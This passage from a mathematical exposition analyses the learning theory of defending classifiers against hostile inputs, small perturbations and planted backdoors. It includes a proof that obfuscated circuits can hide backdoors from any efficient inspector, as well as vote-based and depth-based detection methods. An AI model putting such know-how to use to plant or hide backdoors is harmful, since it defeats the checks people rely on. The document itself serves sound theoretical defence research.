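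They proved that PQ learning is equivalent to reliable learning. A reliable learner receives examples with arbitrary labels and must almost never answer 1 when the label is 0. It must also miss only slightly more of the inputs labelled 1 than the best function in the class that never makes this mistake. It must be able to do the same with 0 and 1 swapped. Reliable learning is no harder than minimising errors on arbitrarily labelled data, and for some classes it seems to be much easier.

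Slice-and-Dice trains an ordinary classifier and divides the inputs into two groups by whether the classifier labels them 0 or 1. In each group, a reliable learner searches for a function that picks out test inputs but very few training inputs. The algorithm rejects the inputs this function picks out and repeats the search.

The circle task shows why the division is necessary. Suppose the training inputs are two opposite points, u and −u, and the test inputs also include another opposite pair, v and −v. The labels of the first pair don't determine those of the second, so Bob should reject v and −v but keep u and −u. No line through the centre can separate the two pairs, because every such line gives opposite points opposite labels. But the half that the classifier labels 1 contains only one point from each pair, and a line can separate those two points.

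Bob can efficiently reject hostile inputs for parities, although nobody knows an efficient ERM for them. A parity adds up a fixed subset of the n input bits and outputs whether the sum is odd. Without noise, Bob can learn it by solving linear equations. With random noise in the labels, the problem is believed to be so hard that several cryptographic systems rely on it. To reject hostile inputs, Bob needs only the noise-free equations. If some of his training inputs add up to x bit by bit (modulo 2), then adding up their labels modulo 2 gives the correct label of x. He answers such inputs and rejects all others.

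This rule never makes a mistake on any input, even one chosen by an attacker with unlimited computation. It also rejects few natural inputs, because among m + 1 of them, at most n can fail to be sums of the others. Bob therefore rejects a fresh natural input with probability at most n/(m + 1). For n = 256, fewer than 26,000 examples are enough to keep this below 1%. Parities therefore have an efficient defence that the lemma, with its ERM condition, doesn't provide.

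Conjunctions, which output 1 when a certain set of conditions on the bits all hold, are easy to fit to noise-free examples. But Kalai and Kanade observe that an efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would also give an efficient PAC learner for DNFs, which are ORs of several conjunctions. Whether DNFs have an efficient PAC learner is a long-standing open problem.

Reliable learning provides the connection. If a DNF has r conjunctions, some conjunction covers at least 1/r of the inputs labelled 1 and none labelled 0. A reliable learner finds a function that does nearly as well. Bob can set aside the inputs this function covers and repeat until few inputs labelled 1 are left. The OR of the functions he has found then approximates the DNF.

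| Class | Fitting noise-free data | Rejecting hostile inputs, for any training distribution | Minimising errors on arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and intervals | easy | easy | easy |
| Parities | easy | easy | no efficient method known |
| Majorities of n bits | easy | about 2^√n steps, up to logarithms in the exponent | known methods take about 2^n steps or more, up to a constant in the exponent |
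| Conjunctions | easy | would solve the DNF problem | at least as hard |

The result for conjunctions doesn't prove that they lack an efficient defence, since flagging a whole batch may be easier than deciding which inputs to reject. It does show that small VC dimension and an efficient learner are not known to be enough.

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) introduces a model closer to the batch defence. The learner sees labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, and runs a test that may reject the whole test set. If the test accepts, the learner must output a classifier with low error on the test distribution. The test must accept when the training and test inputs have the same distribution.

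Bob can turn such a learner into a defence using the comparison from the three-way proof. He publishes f, waits for a large batch, and runs the learner on fresh training examples and a small random sample of the batch. He raises the flag if the test rejects, or if the new classifier disagrees with f on more than 3ε of the batch. If he doesn't raise the flag, the two classifiers disagree on at most 3ε of the batch, so if the new classifier errs on at most ε of it, f errs on at most 4ε, which is within the 7ε allowed.

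Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan gave algorithms for halfspaces (the inputs on one side of a hyperplane), intersections of halfspaces and decision trees. The algorithms assume that training inputs are Gaussian or uniform over bit strings, but allow test inputs from any distribution. The results don't conflict with the difficulty of conjunctions, because that difficulty concerns learners that must handle every training distribution. The assumption also suits learning tasks, because L_n may produce only uniform inputs. Under this assumption, a learner doesn't need to solve the general ERM problem for halfspaces, which is NP-hard in high dimension.

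A test of this kind can reject an entire batch because a small part of it is adversarial. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) addresses this with tests that tolerate a moderate shift. It also gives efficient methods for rejecting individual inputs when learning decision trees or intersections of halfspaces, again under assumptions about the training distribution.

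## What does VC dimension decide about small perturbations and backdoors?

If Bob has unlimited computation, a small VC dimension is enough to protect him against small perturbations and against backdoors. For a class of VC dimension d, about d/ε examples are enough to learn a classifier that withstands any known type of perturbation. Bob can also reliably detect a backdoor that changes far fewer than 1/d of a model's answers. Both results restrict Alice in ways that the earlier games don't, so neither gives a defence against arbitrary inputs.

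### Robust error

Most research on adversarial examples lets Alice change a natural input only slightly. Let U(x) be the set of inputs she may replace x with, for example all images that differ from x by at most a small amount in each pixel. Bob knows U. The robust error of a model f is the probability that she can make it answer a natural input wrongly:

err_U(f) = Pr[f(z) ≠ h(x) for some z in U(x)], with x drawn from D.

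The correct answer for z is the label of the original input x, even if z has a different ground-truth label. If U(x) contains only x, robust error is the same as ordinary error.

Suppose Alice may move each point in the circle task by up to 1°. A line turned 1.8° away from the true one has an ordinary error of 1% and a robust error of about 1.6%. Even the true line has a robust error of 1.1%, because she can push any point within 1° of either end across the line. Many of the results below assume that some function in the class has robust error zero, a condition called robust realisability. In the circle task, D would need gaps around the ends of the line to meet this condition.

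### The adversarial VC dimension

The obvious way to learn robustly is to use a robust ERM, which returns the function in H with the fewest robust errors on the training data. Adversarial training approximates this in practice. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) defined the adversarial VC dimension to bound the number of examples a robust ERM needs.

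Take k labelled examples. Each function in H has an error pattern, which records the examples on which Alice can make it err. The adversarial VC dimension, written a, is the largest k for which some k labelled examples produce all 2^k error patterns. If Alice can't change anything, a equals d. A robust ERM comes within ε of the best robust error in the class once it has a number of examples of order

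(a log(a/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε².

Halfspaces in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1. Cullina and colleagues proved that a is also n + 1 if Alice can move each input a limited distance, under any of the usual distance measures. If she can also change k of the n features by any amount, a falls to n + 1 − k.

For other classes, a can be much larger than d. Suppose the inputs are the points in k dimensions with whole-number coordinates, and each function in H labels one point 1 and all others 0. H has VC dimension 1, but if Alice can change every coordinate by up to 1, a is at least k. For k = 2, suppose the points (−1, 1) and (1, −1) are both labelled 0. Alice can move both of them to (0, 0), only the first to (0, 1), only the second to (1, 0), and neither to (1, 1). The four functions that each label one of these targets 1 therefore produce all four error patterns.

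Bob can still learn this class robustly without any examples, by always answering 0. He is then never wrong on inputs labelled 0, and every function in H fails on inputs labelled 1 anyway, because Alice can move each one to a neighbour that the function labels 0. A large adversarial VC dimension therefore weakens the guarantee for robust ERMs but doesn't show that robust learning is hard.

### Why Bob may have to leave the class

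The function that answers 0 everywhere doesn't belong to the grid class. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) describes a class of VC dimension 1 that Bob cannot learn robustly if he has to output one of its members, even with unlimited data.

A construction that defeats a learner with 100 examples uses 300 inputs whose sets U(x) don't overlap. H contains one function for each choice of 100 of these inputs, called the function's weak inputs. For each weak input x, the function assigns the label 0 to one point of U(x) other than x, and it labels everything else 1. No two functions assign 0 to the same point.

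This class has VC dimension 1. Its functions cannot produce all four labelings of any two points. If the same function labels both points 0, no function gives them different labels. If one function labels the first point 0 and a different function labels the second point 0, no function labels both 0.

Let D be uniform over 200 of the 300 inputs, chosen at random. The function whose weak inputs are the other 100 has robust error zero. Bob sees at most 100 of the 200 inputs, and each input he hasn't seen is one of the 200 with probability at least ½. So whichever function he picks from H, on average at least 50 of its weak inputs are among the 200, and its average robust error is at least 25%. Combining such constructions for every sample size gives a single class that defeats all learners of this kind, including robust ERMs.

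If Bob may output any function, he can take a majority vote of any three different functions in H. At most one of them labels any given point 0, so the vote is 1 everywhere and has robust error zero.

Montasser and colleagues proved that voting works for every class of finite VC dimension and every U. Their learner runs a robust ERM on many small subsets of the training data. It then uses boosting, which repeatedly concentrates on the cases that earlier functions got wrong, to choose functions whose majority is correct on every allowed change to every training example. In the robustly realisable case, the number of examples is at most of order

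(d·d*/ε) log(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε.

Here d* is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of inputs and functions. It is the largest k for which some k functions in H give all 2^k combinations of answers as the input varies. It can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for d = 10, so d·d* could be 20,470. For halfspaces and many other natural classes, d* is close to d or at most polynomial in it.

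### A dimension that replaces VC

Finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. Suppose H contains every function on an infinite set and Alice may replace any input with any other. Only constant answers can be robust, so Bob needs only one example to choose the constant, even though H has infinite VC dimension. A more natural example is a halfspace over infinitely many features, where Alice may change all but k of the features at will. Bob can ignore the features she controls and learn a halfspace in k dimensions.

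Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, found a dimension that determines exactly which combinations of H and U are learnable. They build a graph whose vertices are the data sets of n examples that some function in H labels robustly. An edge joins two data sets that differ in one example if the two versions of that example have opposite labels and Alice can turn both of their inputs into the same z.

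When Bob sees z, he must decide which of the two data sets to believe, so a prediction rule gives each edge a direction. For each data set, we count the examples on which the rule favours a different data set. The new dimension is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph has, however Bob directs its edges, a data set with a count of at least n/3. Robust learning is possible exactly when this dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed is then proportional to the dimension divided by ε, up to logarithmic factors.

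In the example with all functions, a robustly labelled data set can contain only one label. For n > 1, changing one example to the opposite label would leave the data set with both labels, so the graph has no edges and the dimension is at most 1.

The same paper shows that Bob sometimes needs to know U beyond his training data. Its example is a row of positions, each with an input labelled 1, an input labelled 0 and a point between them. At each position, Alice can move only one of the two inputs to the middle point, chosen by a coin flip. If Bob knows U everywhere, he knows the correct answer at every middle point without any examples. If he knows U only at his training inputs, as in adversarial training, he has to guess at the other positions. However many examples he has, his average robust error is at least 1/6 if the row is long enough. The class in this example has infinite VC dimension,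 because its functions can label the middle points in every possible way.

### Robustness needs no more data in the worst case

In February 2025 the known bounds were still exponential in VC dimension, according to *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025). Two preprints removed the exponential factor in August and September 2026. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved that a number of examples of order

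(d + log(1/δ))/ε

is enough for every U in the robustly realisable case. This is the same order as for ordinary learning. Without robust realisability, Hanneke and Shaeiri get (d + log(1/δ))/ε², which again matches ordinary learning, while Montasser's bound has extra logarithmic factors.

Both methods train robust ERMs on random parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. The version by Hanneke and Shaeiri has a short proof. For each subset A of the m training examples, a robust ERM produces a function h_A, and the classifier takes the majority vote of all 2^m functions. An example is called hard if Alice can make the classifier trained on the other m − 1 examples err on it. The claim is that at most 60d examples are hard.

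1. Let q be the number of hard examples. For each one, fix a changed input z on which the vote errs.
2. If A contains a hard example, h_A is right on its z, because it fits that example robustly. Among the subsets that leave the example out, at least half give a function that is wrong on z. An average h_A is therefore wrong on at least q/4 of these inputs.
3. It follows that at least 1/16 of all subsets give functions that are wrong on at least q/5 of them.
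4. For q ≥ d, functions from a class of VC dimension d produce at most (eq/d)^d different error patterns on q inputs. One pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^m/(16(eq/d)^d) subsets.
5. All these subsets leave out the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets do that. So 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d, which is impossible for q > 60d.

The size of U(x) does not matter, because the proof uses only one changed input per hard example. Since each of the m examples was equally likely to be the test input, a vote trained on m − 1 examples has an average robust error of at most 60d/m. For d = 10, about 60,000 examples reduce this bound to 1%. A further vote, over classifiers trained on different amounts of data, gives the same result with high probability.

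Running a robust ERM on all 2^m subsets is impossible in practice, but running it on a random selection of them also works. Montasser's method needs on the order of d* + log(1/δ) calls. He also proved that a learner that relies on a robust ERM may fail if it makes fewer than d* calls, however much data it has. For some classes with d = 10, the robust error is still above 20% with probability at least ⅓ after 2,046 calls. In ordinary learning, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's voting method needs only three ERM calls.

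These bounds describe the worst case over distributions, and for a particular distribution robust learning can still need more data than ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues that, for a family of mixtures of two Gaussians in n dimensions, ordinary learning needs a constant number of examples but robust learning needs at least order √n/log n. A learning task specifies how the distribution is drawn, so it may have such a gap too.

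### Robustness can be hard to compute

A robust ERM may also be computationally infeasible to run. In 2019 Bubeck and colleagues constructed tasks that are easy to learn with low ordinary error. A learner with unlimited time can also learn them robustly from few examples, but under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient learner can. In the same year, Degwekar and colleagues built tasks that, under hardness assumptions, have robust classifiers but no efficient robust classifiers. They also showed that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, one can use the task to build cryptographic tools such as one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert.

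Computational hardness can also help Bob. In 2020, Garg and colleagues described a task where some small input changes fool his classifier, but an efficient Alice cannot find them without breaking standard cryptography.

### The backdoor game

With a backdoor, Alice changes the model instead of the input. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask when Bob can recognise the input that triggers the backdoor. Bob judges a particular input because inspecting the model alone may not be enough. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used digital signatures to build backdoors that no efficient inspection of the model can find.

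The game uses a class F of possible models.

1. Alice chooses a distribution D and an original model f in F.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from D.
3. Alice chooses a model f* in F that disagrees with f on x* but on at most an ε fraction of inputs drawn from D.
4. With probability ½ each, Bob receives either f and a fresh natural input, or f* and x*. He sees the model's full description, can draw more inputs from D, and must say which case he is in.

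If Alice can't find a suitable f*, Bob automatically wins the second case. Here ε limits the damage she may do to the model, so a smaller ε helps Bob.

The trigger has to be random, and Alice has to choose f before she sees it. Otherwise she can win even when F has VC dimension 1. Suppose each model in F outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others, and D is uniform. If Alice could see the trigger x* first, she could choose an f that outputs 1 on x* and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whether Bob received f or f*, he would see a random model from F and an unrelated random input, so he could only guess.

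### The VC threshold and the vote behind it

If F has VC dimension d and Bob has unlimited computation, Christiano and colleagues proved that his best guaranteed probability of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means dε up to constant factors. He can therefore detect backdoors almost perfectly if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

Bob tries to predict the original model's answer on the input he received. He labels m − 1 random inputs with the model he has and applies a method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, which predicts the label of another random input with an error rate of at most d/m. He repeats this with fresh random inputs and raises the flag if most predictions differ from his model's answer on the input he received.

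If Bob has f*, a prediction can go wrong because his sample includes an input on which f* and f disagree. He keeps each sample small, with m about 1/(5ε), so that this happens at most 20% of the time. The vote then makes these bad samples very unlikely to decide the outcome. With d = 10 and ε = 10^(−6), each sample has 200,000 inputs. After 3,000 votes, Bob raises a false alarm at most 0.01% of the time and misses the backdoor at most about 0.02% of the time.

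Bob can't do much better in general. Suppose F shatters d inputs, where d − 1 of them have probability ε each and the last has the remaining probability. Alice chooses f with random labels on the d − 1 inputs. If the trigger is one of these inputs, she flips its label. The resulting model looks like any other random choice of f, so Bob can only guess when he receives one of these inputs. He therefore loses with probability at least (d − 1)ε/2, which is 4.5 in a million in the numerical example.

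### Backdoors and limited computation

The prediction method above takes exponential time. If F has an efficient PAC learner, Bob can use it instead, and the same vote gives an efficient defence as long as ε is below some inverse polynomial in n and 1/δ, where δ is the probability of losing he is allowed. Christiano and colleagues conclude that efficient learnability implies efficient defendability.

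The converse fails, because some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently. A class of 2^n random functions on n-bit inputs is too unstructured to learn efficiently, but any two of its functions almost certainly disagree on about half of all inputs. Alice therefore can't find an f* close to f, and Bob wins by never raising the flag. The example uses a shared random oracle, because nobody could compute the functions efficiently without one. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that an example without an oracle exists if one-way functions do.

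For circuits of polynomial size, no efficient defence exists under standard cryptographic assumptions. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles circuits so that if two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no efficient observer can tell their scrambled versions apart. It also uses a pseudorandom function whose key can be "punctured" at x*. The punctured key computes the function everywhere except at x*, where the function's output still looks random to anyone who has only that key.

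Alice's original model f is an obfuscated circuit for the pseudorandom function. Her backdoored model f*, which differs from f on only one of the 2^n inputs, is an obfuscated circuit that contains the punctured key and the flipped answer for x*. To see why an efficient Bob can't distinguish them, consider an intermediate circuit that contains the punctured key and the correct answer for x*. This circuit computes the same function as f, so obfuscation hides the difference between those two. It differs from f* only in the stored answer, and the correct and flipped answers look equally random to Bob even if he has the punctured key. An efficient Bob therefore does barely better than guessing. The VC dimension of these circuits is polynomial in n, so a Bob with unlimited time would almost always win.

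Decision trees are a natural class for which defence is easier than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If D is uniform, Bob only has to run the input through the tree he received and raise the flag if it reaches an unusually deep leaf.

Suppose f and f* disagree on x*, which reaches a leaf at depth a in f and at depth b in f*. Then they disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. Reaching both leaves fixes at most a + b bits, so these inputs make up at least 2^(−(a+b)) of all inputs. Since the trees disagree on at most an ε fraction of inputs, a + b must be at least log2(1/ε). In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches depth 20 or more with probability at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1%. If ε = 2^(−40) and a is below 20, b must be at least 21, a depth that a random input also rarely reaches. Flagging every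 input that reaches a leaf of f at depth 20 or more therefore gives at most about 0.1% false alarms and 0.1% missed backdoors.

Checking the depth takes a single run of the tree and no training examples. Christiano and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm that learns such trees from random examples, even with uniform inputs. There is one for learners that can choose their own queries. Bob could use it because he has the tree, but it is much slower than checking the depth.

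### Why these results don't cover arbitrary inputs

| | Arbitrary inputs | Perturbations | Backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Alice chooses | a batch, after studying Bob's model | a replacement z in U(x) for a natural input x | a changed model f* for a natural input x* |
| Correct answer | the ground truth on the input she sends | the label of x before the change | the original model's answer on x* |
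| May Bob flag? | yes, the whole batch | no | yes, a single input |
| What VC dimension d gives an unlimited Bob | a defence for batches of order d/ε, up to logarithms | robust learning from order d/ε examples | failure probability of order dε |

These differences change the outcome of the earlier task, where inputs are uniform n-bit strings and d hidden ones are labelled 1. If Alice may send arbitrary inputs, a polynomial-size Bob has no defence against the hidden ones. In the perturbation setting, Bob can answer 0 everywhere with a robust error of only d/2^n, whatever U is. Even if Alice moves a natural input to a hidden one, the correct answer is still the natural input's label, which is almost always 0.

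Letting U(x) contain every possible input doesn't close this gap, because low robust error would then require f to give the same answer on every input, which is useless for any task where both labels are common. Low robust error also doesn't help if Alice may choose which natural inputs to change. If f has a robust error of 1%, she can fill a whole batch with changed versions of the inputs in that 1%. A defence against arbitrary inputs would have to flag such a batch, but robust learning doesn't provide a way to do that.

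Bob's vote against backdoors also fails on the hidden inputs. His retrained models would all output 0 on a hidden input, as his published model does, so he would see no disagreement. The vote is reliable only on average over inputs drawn from D, which is enough in the backdoor game because the trigger is also drawn from D. Conversely, a test for unnatural batches does not help against a backdoor whose trigger is a natural input.

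The settings also differ in what Bob has to compute. Conjunctions have an efficient PAC learner, so they have an efficient defence against backdoors. But an efficient algorithm for conjunctions that rejects arbitrary hostile inputs under every training distribution would solve the DNF problem.

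## Which classification settings lie outside bounded VC dimension?

Four kinds of setting lie outside bounded VC dimension, but many of the tasks in them are still learnable.

| Setting | Example | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite VC dimension | convex sets in the plane | infinite |
| All functions on n-bit inputs | random labels | 2^n |
| VC dimension above the size of the training set | deep neural networks | up to order WL log W, for W weights and L layers |
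| More than two labels, or real outputs | 1,000 image categories, or increasing functions | Natarajan, pseudo- or fat-shattering dimension |

If a small enough circuit can learn a classification task in one of these settings, the general theorems still guarantee an attack or a defence at a quadratic gap. But a large VC dimension doesn't determine which. Convex sets with uniform inputs have a defence against attackers of any size, while random labels have a transferable attack that needs no cryptography.

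### Infinite VC dimension

Thresholds have one parameter and VC dimension 1, but a class with one parameter can also have infinite VC dimension. Let h_t label a number x with 1 if sin(2πtx) is positive and with 0 otherwise. These functions shatter the points 1, 2, 4, …, 2^(k−1) for every k. To produce a given list of k labels, choose t as a binary fraction with the digit 0 for each label 1 and the digit 1 for each label 0, followed by a final digit 1. Multiplying t by 2^(i−1) moves its i-th digit to the first place after the point. The whole number in front of the point only adds full turns, so the sine is positive if the i-th digit is 0 and negative if it is 1. For the labels 1, 0, 1, t is 0.0101 in binary, or 5/16. The angles at x = 1, 2 and 4 are then 112.5°, 225° and 450°, whose sines are positive, negative and positive.

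Convex sets in the plane have infinite VC dimension too. For any k points on a circle, the smallest convex set that contains any subset of them contains none of the others.

When inputs have finitely many bits, as they do on a computer, the VC dimension of sine waves is at most polynomial in the number of bits, but that of convex sets is still exponential. For sine waves, suppose x is an n-bit whole number. As t goes from 0 to 1, the labels change at fewer than 2^(2n) values of t, so there are at most 2^(2n+1) different labellings and d is at most 2n + 1. Bob therefore has a defence if he can run an ERM for sine waves on these inputs. For convex sets, suppose each coordinate has n/2 bits. The grid then contains the points (i, i²) for all i below 2^(n/4). These points lie on a parabola, so convex sets shatter all of them, which is about 33.6 million points when n = 100.

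### Neural networks

The VC dimension of a neural network with a fixed architecture is finite but often much larger than the training set. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves bounds for networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For networks with W weights and L layers, the largest possible VC dimension is at most of order WL log W and at least of order WL log(W/L). In terms of W and the number of units U, it is of order WU.

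The VC dimension can exceed the number of weights because one weight can store many labels in its binary digits. In the construction by Bartlett and colleagues, the first layer selects a weight and later layers extract the right digit from it. Such a network with 53 layers and 1,322 parameters can shatter 10,000 points, because 1,000 of its parameters store ten labels each. Limited precision caps the VC dimension d. If each of the W weights has 16 bits, the log2 |H| bound gives d ≤ 16W.

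For large networks, the standard error bounds are useless even when the VC dimension d is close to the number of parameters W. With m training examples, these bounds limit the difference between the error on training data and the error on new inputs to about √(d/m), up to logarithmic factors. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applies this to an image network with 45 million parameters and to MNIST, a data set with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. If d is about 45 million, the bound is √750, or about 27, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take 4.5 billion images.

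The bound is weak because it has to hold for every function in the class, including those that fit the training data and fail everywhere else. Large networks can represent such functions, as Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 by training standard image networks to fit completely random labels. A good fit to the training data alone therefore cannot explain why a network does well on new images.

Recent work looks to the data and the training method to explain why large networks generalize. *Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks* (2025) notes that the VC bound gets worse as a network gains parameters, while the error measured in experiments stays bounded. It proves that, for ReLU networks with far more parameters than they need, the error on new inputs depends on distances within the data distribution and not on the number of parameters. *Pointwise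 Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) derives a bound from the weights of the trained network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that VC theory is correct but that worst-case counting is too coarse for deep networks, and that classical bounds do not address adversarial robustness.

An explanation of why a network does well on natural inputs doesn't give Bob a defence. His batch test from the bounded case looks for a function that fits his training data but disagrees with his published model f on the batch. This test fails if the class shatters the training inputs and the batch together, because the class then always contains such a function and Bob flags even natural batches.

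### Many labels and real outputs

VC dimension applies only to functions with two possible values. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) lists the Natarajan dimension, the pseudodimension and the fat-shattering dimension as counterparts for functions with other outputs.

The Natarajan dimension applies to problems with several labels. It is the largest k for which some k inputs have two labellings, a and b, such that a and b differ on every input and, for every subset of the inputs, some function in the class agrees with a on the subset and with b on the rest. With only two labels, it equals the VC dimension.

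Bob's batch test also works for K labels. By a lemma of Natarajan, a class of Natarajan dimension d produces at most (2m)^d · K^(2d) labellings of 2m inputs. If we use this count in the earlier argument about false alarms, the test needs

m ≥ (2d log2(2m) + 4d log2 K + log2(1/δ))/ε

training examples and an equally large batch. For d = 10, K = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, that is about 75,000, compared with 32,700 for two labels. The bound becomes infinite if there are infinitely many labels. In that case a finite Natarajan dimension no longer guarantees learnability, as Brukhim and colleagues proved in 2022.

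For functions with real outputs, the pseudodimension is the largest k for which some k inputs, each with a chosen height, allow all 2^k patterns of lying above or below those heights. Straight lines have pseudodimension 2. They can't produce all patterns at three inputs, because the difference between a line with the pattern above, below, above and a line with the opposite pattern would have to change sign twice. Bartlett and colleagues note that, for a neural network with a fixed architecture, the pseudodimension of the outputs equals the VC dimension of the classifier that uses the output's sign, so their bounds apply to both.

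The fat-shattering dimension also requires the function to clear each height by a margin γ, which can make an infinite dimension finite. Increasing functions with values between 0 and 1 have infinite pseudodimension, because they can pass just above or just below any number of rising heights. With a margin of γ, neighbouring heights must be at least 2γ apart, so at most 1/(2γ) of them fit. At γ = 0.05, the dimension is 10. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) suggests that something similar could explain why networks that can fit noise still do well on new data, if they can fit noise only with a small margin. But it also says that the fat-shattering dimension of a neural network is generally hard to compute.

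The two-way theorem usually doesn't cover tasks with real-valued outputs, because it applies only when each input has a single correct label. If a task accepts every prediction within 0.1 of the true value, each input has many valid answers, so the task is not classification.

### Learning under a known distribution

A class of infinite VC dimension is not learnable under every distribution, but it may be learnable under a particular one. What matters then is whether a short list of functions can approximate the whole class. An ε-cover is a list of functions such that every function in H disagrees with at least one of them on at most an ε fraction of inputs drawn from D. In 1991 Benedek and Itai proved that H is learnable under a known D exactly when it has a finite ε-cover for every ε above 0, a result that Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2023) recount in *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal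 Distribution?*

The learner takes an ε/2-cover with N functions and outputs the one that makes the fewest mistakes on its sample. At least one function on the list has error at most ε/2, so the sample only has to be large enough to tell it apart from those with error above ε. According to *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (2019), it is enough to have

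m ≥ 48(ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε.

Suppose the inputs are uniform over a square and the ground truth is a convex set. Divide the square into 800 × 800 cells and approximate the convex set by the cells that lie completely inside it. The set's boundary crosses each of the 1,598 inner grid lines at most twice, so it passes through at most 3,196 cells, or 0.5% of the square. The approximation is therefore wrong on at most 0.5% of inputs. In each row, the cells inside the set form one unbroken run or there are none, so each row has at most 320,401 possibilities. The cover's size N is then at most 320,401^800, and ln N is about 10,100. With ε = δ = 0.01, about 49 million examples are enough. If D were uniform over a huge number of points on a circle, the same class would be unlearnable, because the labels of the points in the sample would give no information about the labels of the others.

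Even the class of all functions is learnable under some distributions. *Elementos da teoria de aprendizagem de máquina supervisionada* (2019) gives the argument for any fixed distribution on a countable set of inputs. A finite number k of inputs has total probability at least 1 − ε, and the 2^k ways of labelling them, with 0 everywhere else, form a cover. For example, if the inputs 1, 2, 3, … have probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the first seven have a total probability of 99.2%. After 590 examples, a learner who memorises labels has seen all seven with probability 99%, in which case its error is below 1%.

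With uniform inputs, learning the class of all functions is infeasible. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) explains Benedek and Itai's lower bound. If the learner already knows the input distribution D, unlabelled inputs give it no information about the ground truth, and each label gives at most one bit. The learner therefore needs about log2 M labels to distinguish M functions. For all functions on 100 bits and error ε = 0.01, this comes to more than 0.85 · 2^100 examples.

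If the learner knows only that D belongs to some family of distributions, nobody has found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for learnability. Benedek and Itai conjectured that learning is possible whenever one bound on ε-cover size holds for every D in the family, but Dudley and colleagues found a counterexample. Hopkins and colleagues proved that one condition is sufficient when such covers exist and that a weaker one is necessary. They also showed that neither condition is both necessary and sufficient.

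A learning task avoids this worst case because everyone knows the distribution, or prior, that produces D and h. Under the definition by Głuch and colleagues, the prior can give every possible pair some probability, so it doesn't have to restrict the class or the distributions. The learner may fail on a δ fraction of draws, so a cover only needs to approximate the likely ground truths, and a single function may be enough.

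### When learnability also gives a defence

A finite cover is enough for learning, but Bob's batch test needs a stronger property to avoid false alarms. Any two functions in H that agree on a large natural sample must also agree on most of the next one. This holds under uniform convergence, which means that, for all pairs of functions at once, the share of sample inputs on which they disagree is close to the true probability of disagreement. Bounded VC dimension guarantees uniform convergence for every D, but some classes with unbounded VC dimension also have it for a particular D.

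The class of convex sets has infinite VC dimension, but when inputs are uniform over a square, a large enough sample gives good estimates of the probabilities of all regions where two convex sets disagree. This is because, on a fine grid, each such region is a union of whole cells, apart from the few cells on the sets' boundaries, and there are only finitely many such unions. Bob therefore has a defence against attackers of any size, as long as he can carry out the search. If Alice fills her batch with points just inside the true boundary that f misclassifies, the true convex set fits Bob's training data and disagrees with f on every point in the batch, so he flags it.

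Benedek and Itai observed that learning is possible without uniform convergence. One example is the class of functions that label finitely many numbers between 0 and 1 with 1 and all others with 0. If D is uniform, the constant answer 0 has no error, so learning requires no examples. But for every batch, the class contains a function that labels exactly the batch inputs 1, so Bob's test would flag every natural batch that doesn't overlap with his training data. Alice can't exploit this by sampling, because she never draws an input labelled 1, though she could if such inputs were rare but not too rare.

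### A transferable attack from random labels

The following example is our own, not a published construction. Inputs are uniform over all 100-bit strings, and each string independently has label 1 with probability ε/2. Every function on 100 bits is possible, so the VC dimension is 2^100. Always answering 0 is wrong on almost exactly an ε/2 fraction of inputs, so the task is learnable to error ε without any examples.

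Alice wants to send a batch of q inputs, half of them labelled 1 (the positives) and half labelled 0.

1. She draws labelled examples until she has q/2 positives and q/2 negatives.
2. She discards the rest, shuffles the inputs she has kept and sends them without their labels.

With ε = 0.01 and q = 1,000, she needs 500 positives, and one example in 200 is positive. So she needs 100,000 examples on average, and 140,000 are almost certainly enough.

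To Bob, the batch looks like 1,000 random strings, because the labels are independent of the strings and selecting strings by label doesn't make them look different. Unless one of Bob's examples coincides with one of Alice's, he has no information about which inputs are positive. With 10^12 examples, the chance of a coincidence is below 10^(−12), and so is the difference between his flag rates on hostile and natural batches. This holds however much he computes. His circuit can't have the labels built in, because the task draws them after the circuit is fixed.

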